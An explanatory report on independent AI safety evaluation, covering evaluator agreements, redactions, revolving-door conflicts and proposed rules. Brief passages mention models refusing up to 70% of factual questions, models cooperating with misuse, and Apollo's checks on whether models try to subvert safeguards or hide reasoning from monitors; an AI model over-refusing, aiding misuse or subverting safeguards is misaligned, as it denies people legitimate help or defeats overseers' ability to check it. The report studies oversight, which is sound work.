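OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written to its safety leadership and remained committed to outside evaluators.

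Both accounts are consistent with a disagreement about what the researchers were allowed to tell outsiders, but they conflict over whether anyone broke a rule and whether a violation was the real reason for the dismissals. Outsiders can't settle either question without seeing the policies and the messages.

The dismissals could harm outside evaluation whichever side is right. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues were dismissed for can't know how much they can safely tell METR, so cautious ones will probably tell it less. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

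### OpenAI's November agreements

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It did not, and METR was one of the four evaluators with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November.

Mowshowitz quotes the terms from the announcements. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR project, on monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor its training runs. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess these claims:

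- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI approves certain employees in advance for contact with Apollo. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee with a serious worry would therefore expect OpenAI to hear about the approach, and it had fired three of their colleagues only weeks earlier in a dispute over sensitive information.

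Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the right to report refusals gives Apollo some leverage, since a published refusal would make OpenAI look bad.

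| Arrangement | Scope and staff contact | Approval and redaction | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots, 2023 | Early versions of GPT-4, and Claude, on informal terms | Findings stayed confidential | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models and non-public information; company staff helped to shape the process | No approval right, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
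| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort | Broad public summary, with sensitive information redacted | Evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | Seven questions about a period OpenAI set; staff answered questions | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad terms | Researchers could state whether important information was missing |
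| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio), October 2026 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve publication | None announced |
| Anthropic's second tier, October 2026 | More information than the first tier | No approval; some redactions | Evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR), October 2026 | Employee-like access from Anthropic's offices | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | METR can challenge redactions publicly |
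| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | One large training run; staff as the work requires | OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR can disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Four claims about subversion; approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Alignment tests; approved researchers | As for METR, and no public results on internal-only models | Transluce can disclose major redactions |
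| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Models during training; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes findings after redaction | Goodfire can disclose major redactions |

Evaluators' publication rights have clearly improved since 2023, but OpenAI's agreements don't provide the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that none of the evaluators could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, who can point out what an evaluator is missing. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for approving, in many cases, each member of the research teams. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that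 METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved, and it promised to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the evaluators get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. She has a point, because a narrow project can test one claim thoroughly, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough to prove false. IT Pro quotes OpenAI as saying that the access will also let evaluators find failures the company did not anticipate. That seems less likely to work when OpenAI has agreed in advance where they may look, whereas an employee can follow a worrying message in Slack to a team nobody had thought to include.

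### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

An evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. This happened to METR in November, in a project that began before Anthropic's embedded programme. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and about 15 staff interviews, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a few items.

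METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop it.

Some of the findings were awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR had read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", NDTV reported. Ajeya Cotra of METR added that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The main estimate was less clearly bad news,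 because investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

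Readers can still see some evidence that progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that is weak evidence, and METR itself pointed out in May that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

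The public mostly has to trust METR on why progress sped up and whether it will continue. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, so readers who see much less could easily reach the wrong conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, in a summary published in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

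ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for withholding what is driving the acceleration: the information is commercially sensitive, and it could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The safety reason is good, but it covers the same information as the commercial reason, so outsiders can't tell which led to a particular deletion. An independent expert who read the full report could judge that better. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena it.

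## Personal ties between developers and evaluators

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. METR disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman drew attention to it in December 2026. METR's report on Anthropic is heavily redacted, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

An evaluator's staff can have ties to a developer even if no money passes between the two organisations. They may have worked for the developer, own shares in it, hope to work there, or have friends, training and beliefs in common with its staff. Each of these ties could bias their judgement for or against the developer.

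| Tie to the developer | Why the evaluator might be too kind | Why the evaluator might be too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Past employment | Loyalty to old colleagues, or faith in methods they helped to design | A grievance, or a wish to prove they have broken with the company |
| Shares still held | A bad report could lower their value | Shares in a rival could gain from a bad report |
| Hope of a job | Reluctance to annoy a future boss | Finding faults shows off their skill |
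| Shared friends, training and beliefs | Trust in people they know, and the same blind spots | A shared fear of catastrophe makes unclear evidence look alarming |

Past employment at a developer also has a clear benefit, because the evaluator knows which records exist and which questions the developer's staff would rather avoid.

### Why METR's founder left OpenAI

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worked at OpenAI for three years and left in the summer of 2022. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Someone who leaves for those reasons is probably more likely to judge her former employer harshly than leniently. OpenAI could also cite this history to dismiss an unfavourable METR report.

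Barnes also had OpenAI shares. In September 2021, while still working there, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them. Barnes wrote in online comments that she later sold all her shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. A former employee who wants to remove a conflict may therefore need the developer's help. Barnes seems to have sold her shares in 2023. Her team's evaluation of GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so she may still have owned some during that work.

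When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements and had threatened to cancel the already earned shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former staff from the clause. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to earned shares and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

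A non-disparagement agreement can only make an evaluator less critical of the developer. Barnes says fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and she assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thinks signing it probably had some effect, because she wanted developers to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with secrets. OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from the clause. She was unsure whether the email had legal force, because the agreement required both parties to sign any changes.

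She considers other pressures stronger. Confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee saw inside the company. Developers can also apply informal pressure, such as by becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's account of her own motives, and people are poor judges of their own biases, but it is fairly credible because she admits to some influence when she could have denied it.

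### A job offer in prospect

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. When evidence is this ambiguous, an evaluator who hopes to join the company can unknowingly choose the interpretation that favors it.

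McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests that the job talks did not decide the result, though nobody outside METR can tell whether a team without that tie would have been firmer. How worrying the case is depends on when the talks began and how much influence the evaluator had over the conclusions.

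### What research on revolving doors has found

The revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that check it, is common in professions much larger than frontier AI testing. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the FDA and found that 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

Credit ratings are a good test of how the prospect of a job affects evaluators, because several agencies rate the same company. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they rated had rated it more favourably than other agencies did, on average by a fraction of one step on the rating scale. The analysts did not favour the other companies they covered. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents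 to firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, pursued their cases harder. They found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

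These results are easier to reconcile given who was hiring. The credit analysts and patent examiners went to work for companies they had judged, while the SEC lawyers went to law firms that wanted their skill at winning cases. A METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic while assessing Anthropic is closer to the credit analyst. An evaluator who hopes to join a different evaluation group is more like the SEC lawyer, and has a good reason to find faults.

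A bias of a fraction of a step matters little if a model is far from a developer's threshold, but it could change the result for a model close to it, especially if the evidence is mostly a matter of judgement. Researchers can compare ratings and patent decisions with other judgements of the same thing. They couldn't yet run the same study on AI evaluators, because two evaluators rarely judge the same model with the same access.

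### People who have worked on several sides

METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI in 2025. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message that OpenAI's economic research was drifting towards advocacy for the company. He then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman objects that the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment. Readers should have known about it, though they might reasonably have expected it to make him harder on OpenAI.

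Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. Consultants like Hewitt can end up judging a product they helped its maker assess, which is a mild form of the self-review that accountants worry about.

Some evaluators move to developers. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, Korbak was at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them. By their accounts, the company's complaint was that they communicated too freely with outside safety organisations. So a developer can also see such moves as a threat, because former evaluators may give their old colleagues more help than the company wants.

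Government institutes also hire people who have worked at AI developers. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, previously worked on governance at OpenAI. Government staff don't depend on developers' fees for their pay, but they may still have friends at their former employers and could return to work there.

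### Friends, training and beliefs in common

Friendships, unlike past jobs, mostly don't appear on a CV. Barnes worked at OpenAI at the same time as Dario Amodei and McCandlish, who left at the end of 2020 and went on to found Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR used to work at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and has worked on its safety policy. Cotra nevertheless said in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold in that policy, so knowing people at a company doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticising it.

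Shared backgrounds seem to affect financial auditors. Yuyan Guan, Lixin Su and colleagues (2016) studied Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as an executive of the company they audited. These auditors gave more favourable opinions than other auditors, especially to companies in financial trouble, and their clients' reported profits showed more signs of manipulation.

Contacts can also be worth a lot of money. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. They knew as much about legislation as before, so the lost revenue had depended on whom they knew. An AI evaluator's contacts inside a developer may similarly help it get invited back, even if none of them are friends.

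Personal ties can also make outside testing less useful, because people who learned the same methods from each other may miss the same things, even when the evaluator has no conflict of interest. Suppose a developer's own testers and an outside evaluator each miss 30% of dangers. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 9% of the dangers will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 30% will get past both, and the outside test will find nothing new.

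Evaluators and developers' safety teams may also agree too readily about which risks matter. Many of them worry most about losing control of AI, and METR exists mainly to study that risk. All four projects that OpenAI agreed in November concern how its models behave in training or whether its tests and monitors would catch misbehaviour, and none is mainly about discrimination, privacy or effects on workers. OpenAI helped to set the projects' scope, so the evaluators' beliefs are only part of the explanation, but an evaluator from a civil rights group would probably have proposed something else.

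The same group has also studied other risks, as Transluce's mental health report shows. Their main worry now looks less eccentric, because the Hugging Face breach was close to the kind of failure METR had set out to look for. They could still be giving too little attention to other risks.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism and the replies

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities connected with effective altruism, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations that has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, has been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and has worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's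 donors.

Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on how a reasonable outsider would see the arrangement. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy asks staff whether publishing the full details of a tie would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same connections with BP and Shell as the companies. He objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions, so learning that particular people have sold their shares or changed their minds would not satisfy him.

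The oil comparison is persuasive about how these ties look, since most people would not accept a group of former Shell staff, with donors who own Shell shares, as the main independent check on Shell. But a map of connections doesn't show how strong each one is. Someone who advised an organisation years ago gets the same kind of line as someone negotiating a salary with the company under review. Bak-Coleman also doesn't show that any tie changed a finding. He has strong views about the risks himself, and describes claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". An evaluator that takes those claims seriously would probably not convince him even if it had no ties to industry.

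People involved in the forum replied by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1, the forum's own standard. He answered in the December post that AEF-1's question about conflicts covers only whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. The METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic could truthfully answer "no". AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and METR did disclose the talks, so the standard did not hide this case. But Bak-Coleman is right that the specific question did not cover the most serious tie.

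### Whether evaluators could come from anywhere else

Defenders of staff moving between AI companies and evaluators say there is little choice. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this movement. One reply points out that people also move between Wall Street, the SEC and the US Treasury, and argues that this makes sense. According to an August 2026 Fortune article, most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models.

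The case for using evaluators who once worked at frontier companies is strongest when the work involves a developer's internal systems. Few people outside the developers have seen a large training run, and someone who hasn't would struggle to tell whether a company's monitoring logs are complete. Excluding all former employees would leave assessments like METR's at Anthropic to people who are easier to mislead.

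The argument that evaluators need experience at AI companies is much weaker for some tests. Biologists can judge whether a model helps with a pathogen, and security specialists can judge whether it can break into a network, without having worked for an AI company. According to Fortune, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise needed. TIME reports that when METR was new, it chose to study whether models could act autonomously partly because this took less specialised knowledge than biosecurity.

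Barnes has also written that developers' willingness to share access and information limited outside testing more than METR's capacity or expertise did, even though METR admitted at the time that it was short of staff. If she is right, developers help create the shortage of evaluators that makes their former employees so hard to replace, because outsiders can learn to examine a company's internal systems only if a company gives them access.

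## Rules that protect evaluators from influence

People who have worked for AI developers, or may later, will probably keep doing much of the outside testing, because few others know the companies' systems well enough. Evaluators therefore need rules that stop these ties, and the wish to be invited back, from affecting what they report. The rules they have written for themselves mostly cover disclosing conflicts of interest. More ambitious proposals would stop developers from choosing their evaluators.

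### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report.

One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This prevents a developer from presenting a subsidiary as an outside tester. It is less clear how the condition applies to an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer. That developer has influence without formal control, because it could ruin the evaluator by ending the contract.

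Evaluators must also clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist includes specific questions about them. Disclosure leaves a conflict in place but lets readers take it into account.

Other conditions cover access and reporting. They give evaluators a published minimum to cite in negotiations, which may help a small non-profit facing a large company's lawyers. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't use it.

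### The loopholes Bak-Coleman alleges

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. He points out that the document is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one, and that AEF-1 does not draw on the large literature on conflicts outside AI. In his hypothetical case, a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at it. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

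| Alleged gap | What AEF-1 contains | How serious the gap is |
|---|---|---|
| No look-back period | A question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | Serious: someone who left the developer last month can answer "no" |
| Job offers | The same question | Serious: METR's evaluator in talks with Anthropic fell into this gap |
| Relatives | A rule on shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant | Partial: it doesn't reach a sister's shares |
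| Control by a competitor | A bar on control by the developer, and a duty to disclose a competitor's stake | Partial: readers would learn of the stake, but the evaluation could go ahead |
| Future access | No specific remedy, according to Bak-Coleman | Serious, but disclosure would add little because nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back |

The general duty to disclose could cover the first four cases, since a sister's shares or a job offer is plainly a potential conflict. Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist has gaps, but wrong to treat them as proof that developers have captured the evaluators. The gaps still matter because a general duty lets evaluators decide whether their own ties count as conflicts.

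These gaps would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman cites the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The same period in AEF-1 would have required METR to list Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI and, until the summer of 2026, Beth Barnes's former job there. Another question could cover discussions about future jobs. On ties to competitors, Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations that write medical guidelines together. A panel member with ties to the maker of a rival drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a conflict could explain a developer's systems to colleagues without helping to write the conclusions.

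Better disclosure may not be enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. METR's staff have reputations to protect, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how they would behave. But it is still a reason to keep looking for bias after an evaluator has filled in a checklist.

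### Recusal, share bans and waiting periods

Recusal means taking people off a piece of work because of a conflict of interest. Apollo Research recuses staff who have financial interests, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Its published rules don't mention past jobs, friendships or job talks. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would lose trust, which covers any kind of tie, but its evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic still took part in the assessment. A policy that combined METR's broad test with Apollo's recusal would be stronger than either one.

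*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules for auditors. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them are proposing rules for their own employers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and lead auditors could not hold shares in the developers they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditors in either direction.

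A ban on owning shares removes evaluators' most direct financial reason to be lenient. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies usually can't sell their shares until a certain period has passed, as Barnes found at OpenAI. A strict ban would therefore temporarily exclude some well-qualified people. A ban that covers only lead auditors is easier to comply with, but it leaves out junior staff, who often run the tests and choose what to show the lead.

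Waiting periods reduce the temptation of a job offer, though a developer could promise a job that starts when the wait is over, or hire the evaluator as a consultant in the meantime. Waiting periods may also discourage people from becoming evaluators, if a year at METR means waiting another year for the best-paid jobs in the field. Employers could pay departing evaluators during the wait, but small non-profits would find this expensive.

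The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* address a separate risk, that a developer will make a shallow check sound thorough. The paper recommends the first level, the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and says leading developers should soon reach the second. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. A developer could still buy a first-level audit and advertise its model as "independently audited", since most customers won't know the levels. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

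### The evaluators' open letter

The researchers' letter of September 2026 concerns evaluators who work inside developers. Besides barring other significant business with developers, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for how developers should treat their evaluators:

- Each developer should take in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff. A single lenient evaluator could then do less damage.
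- Evaluators should be able to talk to the developer's board without a filter.
- The developer's process for redacting reports should have a time limit, which would stop it from delaying a report by never finishing its review.
- Evaluators should have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should include private conversations with staff.

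The letter allows redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", which is probably the easiest condition to exploit. Anthropic could use it to justify much of what it removed from METR's November report.

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted much narrower terms from OpenAI. Some access may well be better than none, but developers have little reason to offer the letter's terms if evaluators accept less. A single evaluator that refuses narrower terms may lose the work to another.

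Anthropic wrote in its October update that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on developers for access and free tokens, so whether it meets this standard depends on what "operationally" means.

Embedded evaluators also have little privacy from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack adequate privacy. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually see the evaluators' questions, so it could prepare its defence or train the next model on the test. METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's laptops. There is no public evidence that Anthropic monitors the team, but its agreement with METR could explicitly prohibit this.

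### Taking the choice away from developers

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. If a neutral body assigned the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one or punish a critic by hiring someone else. The body would need a list of qualified evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 to create a registry of them.

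If a neutral body assigned the evaluators, a developer could still help them as little as possible, for instance by answering slowly or handing over the model late. The body would therefore also have to set the terms of access. It would need power to enforce them, or a developer could leave the scheme.

Evaluators could also take turns. At many American banks with state charters, state and federal supervisors alternate on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that the federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' ratings about twice as often as the state supervisors did. The findings suggest that state supervisors were more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy. Rotating between a government institute and private evaluators would show whether one of them is consistently more lenient. It would be better to draw the order at random,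 because a developer could use a fixed schedule to time its riskiest release for the more lenient evaluator's turn.

Someone also has to check the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, and recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund published assessments of audit quality. These checks could expose a quietly lenient evaluator if the reviewers repeat some of the work. If they only check that the paperwork is complete, they won't be able to tell a careful evaluator from a captured one. The field is so small that many reviewers would probably be the evaluators' former colleagues, so at least some should come from auditing or government.

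### Resident examiners

When METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Bak-Coleman sees the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, who work at power stations, as an example to follow. The regulator moves them to a new site after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff.

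METR's position resembles that of bank examiners in access, but much less in authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and banks must show them their records. Senior examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and no law imposes a waiting period on its staff.

Even with these powers, resident examiners miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of complex trades, although its main regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left figures on the portfolio out of its regular reports. An evaluator working on site at an AI developer could be misled in the same way if staff didn't mention a project that had gone wrong.

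Working inside a bank can also affect examiners' attitudes. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found supervisors who were too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that the deference set in within three weeks. His review relied on interviews, so it doesn't show how common the problem was, but it is still a good reason to rotate the individual evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI and to have off-site colleagues review their conclusions.

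### Protection for testers without a contract

Outsiders can test public models without an invitation, but trying to get past a model's safeguards may break the terms of service. The company can then close their accounts or sue them. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted legal and technical "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. A safe harbor is a law or a company's promise that protects people who test in good faith.

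Software security researchers already have some legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. AI testers face a further problem because the developer controls their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety research, largely because the obstacles it heard about came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law. A safe harbor for AI testers therefore needs to cover account closures as well as lawsuits.

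A company that promises to protect good-faith testing could evade the promise by defining good faith narrowly or by taking months to restore a closed account. A neutral body to decide disputes would help. Protection can also be too broad, since someone who does real damage could call it research. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting only testers and auditors who follow established best practices, while trying to avoid a gap in liability. Avoiding that gap is sensible because an auditor whom nobody could sue would have less to lose by keeping quiet about a fault.

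### Competitors testing each other's models

A rival developer has the skills to test a model and doesn't need the other company's fees. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as them or better in most of its alignment tests.

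Anthropic's finding about OpenAI's o3 is fairly credible because it favoured a competitor. The unfavourable findings are harder to judge, since each company could gain customers if the other looked bad. Each company may also have been too gentle, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on it. Independent evaluators could reduce both problems by repeating a sample of the tests.

Rivals also depend on each other for access. A few weeks before the results came out, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety tests. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither exercise could have affected the decision to release them. A developer is unlikely to show its closest competitor an unreleased model, so cross-testing will probably remain a check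 on published safety claims.

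## Should outside testing before release be required by law?

The conditions evaluators set for themselves and the tests rivals run on each other's models work only while developers agree to them. A law could remove that choice, but as of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to pass an outside safety test before releasing a model. Existing laws and proposals impose weaker duties, which are easy to mistake for compulsory testing.

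### Four duties that a law can impose

A law can require a developer to do any of the following:

- Publish a safety policy and follow it.
- Submit to a regular audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company did what its policy or the law requires.
- Give outsiders access to its models, records and staff, so that they can run tests of their own.
- Pass a test before release, so that a bad result keeps the model off the market.

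Suppose a developer's policy promises only a multiple-choice biology quiz before each release. The company publishes the policy, gives its model the quiz, and an audit finds that it complied. An outside tester with access might then ask the model to plan a real experiment and discover that the model is dangerous, but the developer could still release it. The law would stop the release only if it required the model to pass a test good enough to reveal the danger.

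American law bars drug companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. China has had a similar rule for AI since August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessments mostly concern political and other banned content, so they provide little evidence of whether such a rule would catch dangerous capabilities.

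### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the instruments in this table makes a developer pass an outside test, so the table has no column for that duty.

| Instrument | Publish a policy | Regular audit | Access for outsiders | Who, and from when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but developers must document their tests for regulators | No | Only if the European Commission orders an evaluation | Models with "systemic risk"; August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
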